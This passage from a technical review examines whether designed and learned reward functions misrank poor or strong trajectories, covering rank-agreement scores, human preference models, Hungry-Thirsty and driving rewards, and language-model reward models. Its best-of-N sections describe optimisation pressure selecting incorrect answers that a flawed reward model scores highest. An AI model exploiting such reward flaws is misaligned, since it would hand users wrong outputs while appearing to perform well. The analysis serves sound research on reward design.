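Even with plenty of runs, the scores of two bands may not be comparable. The same amount of error in the reward function produces more discordant pairs in a band whose runs are close in quality than in one whose runs are far apart.

Suppose the designed return of each run equals its true return plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of 5√2, or about 7.1. If two runs have true returns that differ by d, the designed reward misorders them with probability

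Φ(−d / 7.1)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For true returns that differ by 2, this is about 39%, not much better than tossing a coin. For a difference of 20, it is about 0.2%.

Suppose the low band contains runs with true returns of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the high band contains runs with true returns of 60, 70, 80 and 90. Averaged over all six pairs in each band, the formula gives a score of 0.35 for the low band and 0.92 for the high band. The reward function is equally accurate in both bands, but a designer who looked only at the scores would conclude that it fails on poor runs.

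The runs that Muslimani and colleagues used largely avoid this problem. With the same error, their low and high bands would both score 0.76 on average, because they span similarly wide ranges. Bands defined by percentiles are riskier. If most early runs have almost no non-hungry steps, runs in the lowest 5% may differ by only one or two steps, while those in the top 5% may differ by twenty.

One remedy is to compare pairs of poor runs with pairs of good runs that have the same gap in true return. In the published sample, the runs with 1 and 9 non-hungry steps differ by 8, as do the runs with 66 and 74. With a larger sample, the designer could group pairs by gap, such as 5 to 10 steps, and report the share of discordant pairs in each group and band. If poor runs still have more discordant pairs at the same gap, the narrow range does not explain the difference. This method requires a numerical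 measure of quality, such as a task metric, because a ranking alone does not give the size of the gaps.

The results should also report the number of ties and whether they come from the stakeholder or the reward function. A stakeholder who sees no meaningful difference between two poor runs should call them equal instead of guessing, but such ties can lower the score. Suppose the stakeholder considers three of the four low runs equally bad and the fourth better, and the reward function gives all four different returns and ranks the fourth highest. Three pairs are concordant and the stakeholder ties the other three, so the score is 3/√(3 × 6), or 0.71, although the reward function contradicts none of the stakeholder's preferences. A reward function that gives all poor runs the same return provides no guidance among them, which is a different fault from reversing their order and guiding the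 agent the wrong way.

Finally, each band score needs a confidence interval. With many ranked runs, the designer can repeatedly draw a smaller set from the same band, score it, and see how much the result varies, as Muslimani and colleagues did for the overall score. With few runs, the designer can resample the runs but not the individual pairs, because the pairs share runs. Each run in a band of four belongs to three of the six pairs, so one unusual run can put all three in the wrong order. Treating the pairs as independent would make the interval too narrow.

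### A task metric or a person

The correct ranking has to come from a person or a metric. In the user study by Muslimani and colleagues, participants received a ranking that supposedly came from an expert in the task, but the researchers had produced it by counting non-hungry steps. A metric like this can rank 1,200 runs at once, but it also ranks a run with 6 non-hungry steps above a run with 1, when a person might reasonably call both failures. Some apparent errors in the low band may therefore reflect differences that no stakeholder cares about.

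Many tasks have no such metric, so people have to compare the runs. They may not judge runs by total reward, even when they know the reward function. Researchers who learn reward functions from human preferences usually ask people to compare segments, which are short clips from longer runs. They have two main models of how people choose between segments.

The partial-return model assumes that people compare the sum of the rewards inside each segment. If these sums are S_A and S_B, the probability that a person prefers segment A to segment B is

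P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S_A − S_B))

The regret model assumes that people instead consider how far each segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V(s) be the highest expected return available from state s. If chance plays no part in the task, the regret of a segment is

regret = V(first state) − [S + V(last state)]

A segment's regret is the return the agent lost by acting as it did in the segment. The probability of preferring A has the same form as before, with S_A − S_B replaced by the regret of B minus the regret of A.

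*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) gives a pair of segments on which the partial-return and regret models disagree. An agent loses 1 for every step until it reaches a goal. In the first segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts a 50% chance of preferring either. If both start five steps from the goal, the highest possible return from the start is −5. The first segment ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts a 98% chance that a person will prefer the first.

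The regret model fits the available human data slightly better than the partial-return model. Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The partial-return model had a prediction error of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. This means the models assigned typical probabilities of roughly 54% and 57% to people's actual choices. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment that left the van in a better position, which the partial-return model cannot explain.

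Those data are less informative about very bad behaviour. Knox and colleagues discarded all answers from anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, because they took this as a sign of inattention or misunderstanding. They also left out every "can't tell" response. Both choices are reasonable for learning a reward function, but they remove evidence about how often people misjudge poor trajectories or cannot compare them.

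### How people can misjudge poor trajectories

A person who judges by partial return may prefer a segment that ends just before a disaster. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, it escapes a serious crash with only a scrape. A partial-return judge would prefer the first clip because the scrape lowers the second clip's reward, while the coming crash is outside the first clip.

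The same habit would create many ties among short clips from poor Hungry-Thirsty runs. If the agent never eats in either of two clips, it is hungry at every step of both, even if it has drunk and is walking to the food in one and is going in circles in the other. A designer can avoid most of this distortion by showing people complete runs. The two models agree exactly when chance plays no part, both segments start in the same state, and both continue to an end state after which no more reward is possible. Hungry-Thirsty meets these conditions only partly, because the agent becomes thirsty at random and the runs stop after 200 steps rather than at such an end state.

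Judging by regret causes a different problem when outcomes depend on chance. The regret model then compares each action's expected return with that of the best available action, so bad luck adds no regret. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to win 11 or lose 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better decision. A person who judges by regret therefore considers the winning and losing gambles equally good and prefers both to the safe action.

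The true returns rank the win first, the safe action second and the loss third. The regret judge ranks one pair in the same order, reverses another and ties the third, so TAC is 0 even though the reward function is exactly right. The same mismatch could occur in the low band of a real sample, which is likely to include reasonable decisions that turned out badly. Comparing policies by expected return, with many runs to illustrate each one, would again reduce the problem.

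The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour. Knox and colleagues designed the delivery task so that bad driving would be easy to identify but the best route would be hard to work out from most positions. Many real tasks are probably similar. In such tasks, people can agree that two runs are poor without being able to say which is further from the best behaviour, especially when the agent has reached situations that a competent driver would never be in.

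People's beliefs about the agent also matter. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car made a mistake, and the other showed more cautious driving.

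After filtering out inattentive participants and balancing the groups, the researchers had 46 people in each. They analyzed only answers in which participants reported extremely high confidence. Those who had watched the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had watched good driving (p = 0.015), although the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video.

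If trajectories are divided into quality bands, someone who watches all the poor ones first may come to think of the agent as incompetent and judge later risks more harshly. Mixing the bands and varying the order between people would spread this effect more evenly but not remove it, because the trajectories themselves are evidence of what the agent can do.

The designer also should not always tell people to assume a perfect agent. In a simulated grid task with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often the agent acted at random and how often the simulated judge expected it to. When the agent acted at random half the time, preferences from a judge who expected perfect control taught it to walk too close to the cliffs, and its average return was −8.45, compared with −7.36 when the judge's expectation was correct. But with 10% random actions, the judge who expected perfect control produced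 a higher return than the judge whose expectation was correct, 3.11 against 1.47.

### Asking people for the right comparison

A designer can influence which standard people use. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing so in the delivery task. One was to display each segment's partial return or regret, which moved people's answers towards whichever quantity was shown. This method requires the true reward function, which a designer usually does not have.

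Teaching people to calculate either partial return or regret also brought their preferences closer to the corresponding model, with ten people in each group. When the researchers taught the method in the delivery task and then asked for preferences in a new spaceship task, the effect remained for partial return but not for regret. They suspect that calculating regret was too tiring. Even so, the untrained group in the new task followed the regret model more closely than the trained group followed the partial-return model.

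Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers towards partial return by a statistically significant amount. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved them slightly towards regret, but not significantly. Each of these groups had only nine people. In a version of the task with random outcomes, a question meant to encourage a third standard based on the change in expected return significantly moved answers towards regret instead.

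TAC compares the stakeholder's ranking with returns, so the instructions should ask about the total outcome of a complete run, including any luck. They should explain that a cautious run with a poor result ranks below a reckless run with a good one. If the stakeholder rejects that rule because they care about risk, the designer should ask them to rank policies instead of single runs. The designer can test the instructions in a small pilot before asking people to rank the rest. The pilot should include a few pairs in which the more cautious run had the worse result, to show whether people rank by outcome or by caution.

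## Whether designed rewards fail mostly on poor trajectories

Direct evidence that designed rewards fail mostly on poor trajectories comes from one student poster about the Hungry-Thirsty grid. It reports that 78% of human-designed reward functions were misaligned on poor runs, compared with 5% on good ones. The poster omits details that could change what these figures mean, but the pattern has a plausible cause, and a review of published driving rewards found similar errors.

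### The 2024 poster

In their poster *Evaluating the Alignment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, Khandoker, Muslimani and Taylor asked how closely human-designed reward functions agree with the task metric and whether that agreement depends on trajectory quality. Khandoker made the poster in a summer research programme under the supervision of Muslimani and Taylor, who later published TAC with other colleagues. The University of Alberta's archive lists it under Khandoker's name as *Evaluating the Alignment of Reward Functions*, dated 9 August 2024.

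The researchers collected 10,000 runs of 200 steps on the 4 by 4 grid. They used twelve random seeds, placed the food and water at random, and started the agent on a random square in each run. They grouped the runs by quality into lower, middle and upper bands with percentile limits, such as the bottom 1% or the top 20%. They drew 50 runs at random from a band and ranked them twice, by the task metric and by return under a human-designed reward function. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau and averaged it over the twelve seeds. This amounts to a within-band TAC with the task metric in place of the stakeholder.

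Besides the two percentages, the poster gives results for three reward functions. The four numbers for each are again the rewards for being both hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither.

| Reward function | Agreement with the task metric |
|---|---|
| [0, 0, 1, 1] | About 1 in every band |
| [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10] | About 1 in every band |
| [−10, 0, 10, 0] | None in the bottom 1%, and worse in the top 1% than in wider bands |

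The top two rows are little evidence of how well people design rewards. [0, 0, 1, 1] is the task metric. [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10] is the same metric rescaled and shifted, because a run with N non-hungry steps has an undiscounted return of 10.5N − 100. Both must rank the runs correctly in any band, so their scores are mainly a check that the calculation works.

The reward function [−10, 0, 10, 0] is more informative because it ranks even the best runs badly. It gives no reward when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, the condition in which it can keep eating. It gives a positive reward only when the agent is thirsty but not hungry, which lasts one step at a time because a thirsty agent cannot eat again and is hungry on the next step. The function therefore mostly penalises thirst. Khandoker and colleagues conclude that people are worse at designing rewards that fit low-performing trajectories.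 That may be true of most functions in their set, but this one is an exception.

### What the percentages could mean

The poster doesn't define "misaligned". Fifty runs make 1,225 pairs. If any score below 1 counted as misaligned, a reward function would only have to get one pair wrong. If only negative scores counted, and there were no ties, it would have to get more than half of the pairs backwards. The finding that 78% of reward functions were misaligned on poor runs would be far more worrying under the second definition. The cut-off was probably below 1, because otherwise 95% of the functions would have had to rank every sample of good runs perfectly.

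It doesn't give the number of reward functions either. The public data set from the study by Booth and colleagues contains 31, but 78% and 5% cannot both be rounded shares of 31. If the researchers counted each function once, the smallest number that fits both is 37, with 29 misaligned on poor runs and 2 on good ones. With at least that many functions, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The greater risk is that the method produces lower scores for poor runs.

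A cut-off can turn the narrow-range problem into a large difference between percentages. In the invented example from the previous section, a reward function with the same amount of error in both bands scored 0.35 on poor runs and 0.92 on good ones. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would count as misaligned in the lower band and aligned in the upper. If most human-designed functions behaved like this, the poster's result would follow even though none of them was less accurate on poor runs.

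Ties could have the same effect. Suppose that 45 of the 50 poor runs have no non-hungry steps and the other five have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The task metric then distinguishes only 235 of the 1,225 pairs. A reward function that gets all 235 right, but gives every run a different return, scores

235 / √(235 × 1,225) ≈ 0.44

on tau-b. It contradicts none of the metric's preferences, but a cut-off of 0.5 would still label it misaligned. [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10] would score 1 on the same runs because it ties exactly the runs that the metric ties. The well-aligned examples therefore couldn't have alerted the researchers to this problem.

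Some of the poster's results suggest that band width matters. The scores varied less in wider bands, and [−10, 0, 10, 0] did better in wide upper bands than in the top 1%, where runs probably differ by only a few non-hungry steps. The poster gives neither the band width for the 78% and 5% figures nor the policy that generated the 10,000 runs. If the agent acted at random, the lower band would contain mostly aimless wandering. A trained agent could also have contributed runs in which it stood at the water and drank, which are much harder for many reward functions to rank.

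All the results come from one small grid. No person ranked any of the runs, so some of the errors among poor runs may not matter to a stakeholder.

Two later papers by some of the same researchers leave these questions open. *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment* (Muslimani, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a NeurIPS workshop paper, introduced TAC. According to its abstract, it measures how common and severe misalignment is in human-designed rewards and examines how misalignment affects training. The abstract gives no figures and doesn't mention trajectory quality. The 2025 paper by Muslimani and colleagues reports no scores for individual bands.

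### How thirst could produce the pattern

Even a fair measurement may find more errors among poor runs, because the time spent thirsty varies more among them. An agent that fails at the task may be thirsty for almost the whole run or hardly at all, while an agent that eats often cannot be thirsty for long, because it has to drink before it can eat. A reward function that penalizes thirst can therefore misrank poor runs more easily than good ones.

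The reward function [−1, −0.05, −0.25, 1] comes from the user study by Muslimani and colleagues. It isn't obviously bad, since agents trained on it averaged 37.5 non-hungry steps, compared with 1.2 for the alternative that participants saw beside it. The next table applies this function, without discounting, to four invented runs of 200 steps. For simplicity, the agent is never thirsty without also being hungry.

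| Run | Neither | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry only | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor A | 2 | 150 | 48 | −150.4 |
| Poor B | 0 | 20 | 180 | −29 |
| Good C | 90 | 15 | 95 | 70.25 |
| Good D | 66 | 10 | 124 | 49.8 |

A is slightly better than B by the task metric because the agent ate twice in A. But B has a much higher return because the agent spent most of that run by the water and was rarely thirsty. The returns put C and D in the right order, and both above A and B. The reward function therefore misorders one of the six pairs, the one in the poor band.

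To see how large the thirst penalty must be to cause a mistake, let N be the number of non-hungry steps and h the number of steps on which the agent is both hungry and thirsty. With rewards [a, b, c, d] and no "thirsty only" steps, the return is

200b + (d − b)N − (b − a)h

The task metric depends only on N. The last term is the source of the errors, and its importance relative to eating is

w = (b − a) / (d − b)

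The weight w is the number of non-hungry steps that the reward function values the same as avoiding one hungry and thirsty step. The reward function ranks a pair in the wrong order if the better run has more thirst and w times the difference in h is larger than the difference in N. A and B differ by 2 non-hungry steps and 130 thirsty ones, so any w above 0.015 puts them in the wrong order. C and D differ by 24 non-hungry steps and 5 thirsty ones, so only a w above 4.8 does the same.

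| Reward function | w | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10] | 0 | Right | Right |
| [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5] | 0.08 | Wrong | Right |
| [−0.9, −0.7, −0.4, 1.1] | 0.11 | Wrong | Right |
| [−1, −0.05, −0.25, 1] | 0.90 | Wrong | Right |
| [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] | 1.86 | Wrong | Right |
| [−10, 0, 10, 0] | No limit | Wrong | Wrong |

Most of these functions fail on the poor pair and succeed on the good one, although their thirst penalties differ greatly. The function [−10, 0, 10, 0] fails on both pairs because it gives no extra reward for eating, so the denominator of w is zero. It still ranks both good runs above both poor ones. This may explain why it scored better in wide bands than in the top 1%, since wide bands contain more pairs that clearly differ in quality.

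The row with a w of 0.08 shows the best reward function Singh and colleagues found in their version of the task. A reward function can therefore count as misaligned on poor runs and still be good to train on.

The four runs also exaggerate the contrast, because the good pair differs by 24 non-hungry steps and the poor pair by only 2. If D had 88 non-hungry steps instead of 66, with the same 10 hungry and thirsty steps, the reward [−1, −0.05, −0.25, 1] would give it a return of 72.9 and rank it above C. The comparison therefore has to use good and poor pairs with equal gaps in quality.

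Suppose h is normally distributed and unrelated to N, with a standard deviation of 50 steps among poor runs and 10 among good ones (also invented values). With w = 0.90, the share of pairs in the wrong order is as follows.

| Gap in non-hungry steps | Poor runs | Good runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 44% |
| 5 | 47% | 35% |
| 20 | 38% | 6% |

The reward function makes more errors on poor runs at every gap, so a difference would remain after correcting for the narrow range. But when runs differ by only two steps, it does little better than chance in either band. A comparison limited to the bottom and top 1% could therefore miss much of the real difference, or show a difference mainly because the runs in one band are closer together.

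Thirst may even help the reward function rank good runs correctly. An agent that happens to become thirsty less often has more time to eat, so less thirst tends to go with more non-hungry steps. Among poor runs, this relation can disappear or reverse, as when an agent stays at the water and never eats. The model above omits the relation, so it probably overstates the errors among good runs.

Human designers often add the kind of penalty that causes these errors. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to design a reward function for the task. Of these, 97% included some guidance beyond the task metric, and 83% chose numbers by judging how good or bad each condition was in itself. One participant gave −1 to being hungry and thirsty, calling it the worst possible state, and −0.25 to being only hungry, because that was less bad. This ranking gives w a positive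 value, which in Marklund and colleagues' terms treats a means as an end.

If most functions on the poster had a thirst penalty, this mechanism would explain many errors among poor runs and few among good ones. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a researcher could do so with existing runs by measuring how much h varies in each band, then replacing a with b in each reward function so that the penalty for hunger is the same with or without thirst. If thirst is the cause, most of the errors in the lower band should disappear.

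### Poor runs that outrank good ones

The figure of 5% for good runs may make human-designed rewards look better than they are. In a different test, Booth and colleagues computed the optimal policy for each reward function participants submitted, then checked whether it performed as well on the task metric as the best possible policy. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 functions passed. Only 14 still passed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

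A longer walk between food and water gives the agent more time to become thirsty. On the 4 by 4 grid, the shortest route between them takes 3 steps in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest. One participant submitted the reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which passed when food and water were in adjacent corners. When they were in opposite corners, the optimal policy under this reward kept the agent hungry but not thirsty instead of sending it to the food.

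A reward function can fail this way and still score high in the upper band. That band contains only good runs, so its score doesn't measure whether a drinking run outranks them. The lower band compares the drinking run only with other poor runs. For example, the reward function [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] correctly ranks C above D, so it could be among the 95% that the poster counts as aligned on good runs, even though it ranks the earlier drinking run far above the commuting run.

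The poster's percentages and the results of Booth and colleagues may come from different sets of reward functions, so they can't be compared directly. A study of quality bands should also report how often a poor run outranks a good one. It should report each layout separately, because an average over twelve seeds can hide the failure of a reward function that works in most layouts but not when the food is far from the water.

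### Crashing and parking in published driving rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* provides evidence from a more realistic task. It reviews 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Knox and his co-workers examined ten of the papers in detail and could calculate the necessary returns for nine. As described earlier, seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return to a drive that crashed halfway than to a car that stayed parked. Neither car reaches its destination, so these functions misrank two poor trajectories. The nine papers date from 2017 to 2020, so the results describe research practice at that time.

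The other two functions preferred the parked car to a certain crash, but they could still accept a high risk of crashing. To measure this, the reviewers calculated an indifference point, the probability of success p at which the reward function values driving and staying parked equally:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

With the returns from the earlier driving example, this becomes

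0 = 10p − 50(1 − p)

The solution is p = 5/6. The reward function ranks driving above parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six, so it ranked the policy with a one-in-ten chance of crashing higher.

The reviewers then converted this probability into an accident rate:

kilometres per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a successful trip

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, which is 5 here, and the 0.5 accounts for the half-trip before the crash. If a trip is 10 km long, one collision every 55 km is acceptable under the example function.

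Knox quotes a reward function with a similar result, which Isele and colleagues used in 2018 for a car crossing an intersection. It gives 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step. Without the step penalty, p is 10/11, so crossing has the same expected reward as not crossing when one crossing in 11 ends in a crash. If a crossing is 50 metres long, that is about one collision every half kilometre. The step penalty lowers the reward for a long wait, which can raise this break-even crash rate further.

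The reviewers compared the nine functions with estimated crash rates for US drivers. They based the estimates on police-reported collisions and assumed that being drunk makes a driver 37 times as likely to crash. None of the functions required a car to be safer than a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. The most cautious one would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as such a driver, or roughly 74,000 times as often as a typical driver of that age. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where road safety is the wrong standard.

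A designer might justify a small crash penalty as an aid to learning, because an untrained agent crashes often and a realistic penalty may teach it to stay parked and never improve. The reviewers accept that this can happen but suggest other remedies, such as starting from a policy that already drives fairly well. A designer could also start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. If the penalty stays small, the reward function still penalizes crashes too little after the agent has learned to drive.

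A realistic penalty for a collision can be very large. If a successful 10 km trip has a return of 10, a parked car has a return of 0, and the designer wants no more than one collision in 100,000 km, a crash needs a return of about −100,000. Knox warns about software that clips rewards, meaning that it replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest allowed value. If the limits were −1 and 1, the penalty for a collision would be no larger than the reward for reaching the destination.

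The crash penalty is too small and the thirst penalty is too large, but each affects a comparison only if at least one of the trajectories incurs it. Two drives that both arrive without a collision keep the same order whether the crash penalty is 1 or 100,000, so an error in its size doesn't change the ranking of good drives.

Other parts of the same reward functions do affect good drives. The reviewers judged that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded particular ways of driving, not just results. One reward function penalises lane changes, so it can rank a car that stays close to an erratic driver above one that moves safely away. The racing game's researchers acknowledged that rewarding the car for staying in the centre of the track kept it from taking the fastest line.

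The ten functions examined in detail also left out at least one thing that the reviewers thought a driving reward should measure, such as passenger comfort. If a reward function ignores comfort, a smooth drive and an otherwise equal one with hard braking have the same return, although passengers would prefer the smooth one. The review did not count errors among good drives, so it cannot show whether errors are rarer among them than among poor drives.

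## Learned reward models on weak and strong outputs

Reward models for language models offer a second test of whether rewards fail mostly on poor behaviour. Developers train these models on preferences between answers instead of writing them by hand, and researchers have tested them on far more comparisons than exist for Hungry-Thirsty. In the clearest comparison by output quality, reward models made more errors between two strong answers than between two weak ones, the opposite of the 2024 poster's pattern. Much of that difference may come from ties and from strong answers being closer in quality.

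### Training and testing a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single score for an answer to a prompt. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, and each pair has a label for the better answer. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers the first. It uses the same formula as the partial-return model described earlier, with an answer's score in place of a segment's summed rewards. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels as probable as possible. An answer can be treated as a trajectory and its score as the return.

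Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Without ties, TAC equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so 50% accuracy corresponds to a TAC of 0 and 75% to 0.5.

Even a perfect reward model cannot reach 100% accuracy if the labels are noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the better answer 95% of the time when the true scores differ by 3, but only 62% of the time when they differ by 0.5. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise warns that pairs of very similar answers can have noisy labels. The maximum expected accuracy is therefore lower on close pairs, whether both answers are good or both are bad.

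### Two strong answers or two weak ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, measured accuracy separately on strong and weak answers. They tested rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria, rather than a Bradley–Terry reward model. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and gave each a weight from 1 to 3. A smaller model checked each answer against the list. An answer's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight.

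The strong pairs came from Qwen3-8B and the weak pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base, the less capable model it was built on. On general prompts, the base model's answers won about 5% of comparisons with the stronger model's. GPT-4.1 also decided which answer in each pair was better, and the researchers treated its choice as correct. They used 1,000 prompts and counted ties in the rubric scores as errors.

They repeated the test after refining the rubrics. In each refinement, GPT-4.1 compared two answers from other models and added criteria that distinguished them. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse set from a wider group of models.

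| Answers used to refine the rubric | Accuracy on strong pairs | Accuracy on weak pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Errors are more common among strong answers in every row, and a gap of 20 to 26 points is too large to be chance. Refinement with great answers mostly helped on strong pairs. Zhang and colleagues focused on those pairs because, in their theoretical analysis, errors among the best answers do the most harm when training pushes a language model towards high scores.

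The accuracy of 40.3% is below chance, probably because of ties. Zhang and colleagues point out that yes-or-no criteria can easily give two good answers the same score. If the rubrics never tied two weak answers, and were as accurate on the untied strong pairs as on the weak pairs (66.2%), ties on 39% of the strong pairs would explain the whole difference. The rubrics would then be leaving those pairs unranked rather than ranking them backwards.

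The narrow-range problem applies here too. Two answers from a capable model are probably close in quality, while a base model can give a sensible answer one time and a useless one the next. GPT-4.1's choices are also likely to be less reliable when the answers are close. Because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, the accuracies may not match what people would have found.

*From Scores to Preferences* (2025) measured how often reward models for recorded speech misranked pairs of recordings, grouping the pairs by the difference in their average human ratings. Even the best conventional model ranked at least 40% of the closest pairs incorrectly, and every model made far fewer errors as the gap widened. If reward models for text behave similarly, the difference in error rate between strong and weak pairs could shrink considerably once researchers compare pairs with equal gaps.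 A fair test would also need several human labels for each pair and a separate count of ties.

### Benchmarks that group answers by skill

Most benchmarks for reward models compare a good answer with a bad one. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), most of the 1,865 prompts come with one correct answer and three incorrect ones. A reward model passes one of these prompts if it gives the correct answer the highest score, so random scoring would pass 25% of them. The highest-scoring model in the published results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%, but its results varied widely with the kind of mistake in the incorrect answers.

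| Domain | Fault in the incorrect answers | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Off topic or unresponsive | 98.4% |
| Safety | Wrong decision about whether to comply with a request | 96.7% |
| Factuality | False statements, some of them subtle | 84.6% |
| Math | Wrong solution | 77.6% |
| Precise instruction following | Breaks one exact instruction, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3% |

This measure is stricter than pairwise accuracy because a single ranking error fails the whole prompt, as *RMGAP* (2026) notes about a similar test. A failed prompt contains one to three wrong comparisons, so the 66.3% in the last row corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of between 66% and 89%, and the 98.4% in the first row to at least 98%.

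The errors are concentrated in pairs where the correct and incorrect answers differ only slightly in their text. In the last domain, Malik and colleagues checked by hand that following the extra instruction had not made the correct answer worse in other ways. An incorrect answer there can be well written and helpful apart from one forbidden letter, but a user who needed text without that letter would consider it a failure, so these are not pairs of two strong answers. None of the five domains compares incorrect answers with each other, so their scores cannot be used to test the poster's claim about poor trajectories.

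A sixth domain, Ties, has 102 prompts, many with several equally correct answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it to test four reward models. The models scored correct answers clearly above incorrect ones in 93% to 99% of comparisons. However, they gave equally good or equally bad answers nearly the same score (within 10% of the spread of scores for that prompt) only 35% to 45% of the time.

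In one example, the prompt asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. A Skywork reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, although both won titles that year. Jack Sock, who did not, received −18.8, so an incorrect answer ranked above a correct one. The percentages combine pairs of correct answers with pairs of incorrect ones, so they don't show which group has more of these unnecessary differences in reward. They also depend on the assumption that all incorrect answers to a prompt are equally bad.

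A higher benchmark score does not always mean a more useful reward model. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers, benchmark scores correlated with the quality of the results at 0.87. But when they trained language models with 17 of the reward models, those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 worked about equally well. Results were much worse if the reward model and the language model had different origins, or if the reward model's training prompts differed from those used to train the language model. Accuracy also counts every error equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that errors affect training differently.

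### Weak answers with very high scores

A reward model can have high pairwise accuracy and still give the highest scores to a few incorrect answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows how this happens when scores vary more among incorrect answers than among correct ones.

Suppose the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while those of incorrect answers are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A correct answer then outscores an incorrect one 81% of the time. But 0.62% of incorrect answers score above 5, compared with 0.13% of correct ones. If correct and incorrect answers are equally common, incorrect answers outnumber correct ones by more than four to one among those scoring above 5.

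This matters in best-of-N selection, where a language model generates N answers and the user receives the one with the highest score. Increasing N at first makes the user more likely to receive a correct answer, but eventually makes them more likely to receive an incorrect one with an extremely high score. Such an answer resembles the drinking run in Hungry-Thirsty, which has a higher return than much better behaviour.

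In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) simulated reward models whose errors were largest for poor answers. In four of six settings, the true quality of the selected answer rose and then fell as N increased, and in the worst case it ended below that of an answer chosen at random. One of the failing reward models still had a ranking accuracy of 0.83. When the errors were largest for good answers, quality did not fall in any of the six settings. Large errors on poor outputs can therefore be much more dangerous than average accuracy suggests.

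Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model, with 32 answers to each prompt. Failures at the top of the score range were rare and occurred only in code generation. This is evidence against a general tendency to give terrible answers the highest scores. However, a flaw that affects only the top 1% of scores has little effect until around 100 answers are sampled per prompt, so it could easily go undetected with 32. The researchers also sorted answers by score rather than true quality, so their results do not show how well the models rank weak answers against each other.

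### Disagreement with human labels

Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., AAAI, 2025) studied a reward model that the OpenAssistant project had trained partly on 160,800 pairs of conversations from Anthropic, labelled by which conversation people considered more helpful or harmless. Even after this training, the model gave the higher score to the rejected conversation in 26% of the pairs, which is a TAC of 0.48 if ties are ignored.

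An earlier version of the reward model, trained without these pairs, ranked 57% of them correctly. The additional training corrected the order of 26% of the pairs but reversed another 8% that had been correct.

Revel and colleagues then had GPT-4 Turbo label the same data. It agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model ranked correctly, 47% of those that training had reversed, and 34% of those that both versions got wrong. These rates imply that GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label in about 38% of the reward model's apparent errors, or 10% of all pairs. Many of the human labels in the remaining apparent errors may be careless or ambiguous, although GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could also be making the same mistake.

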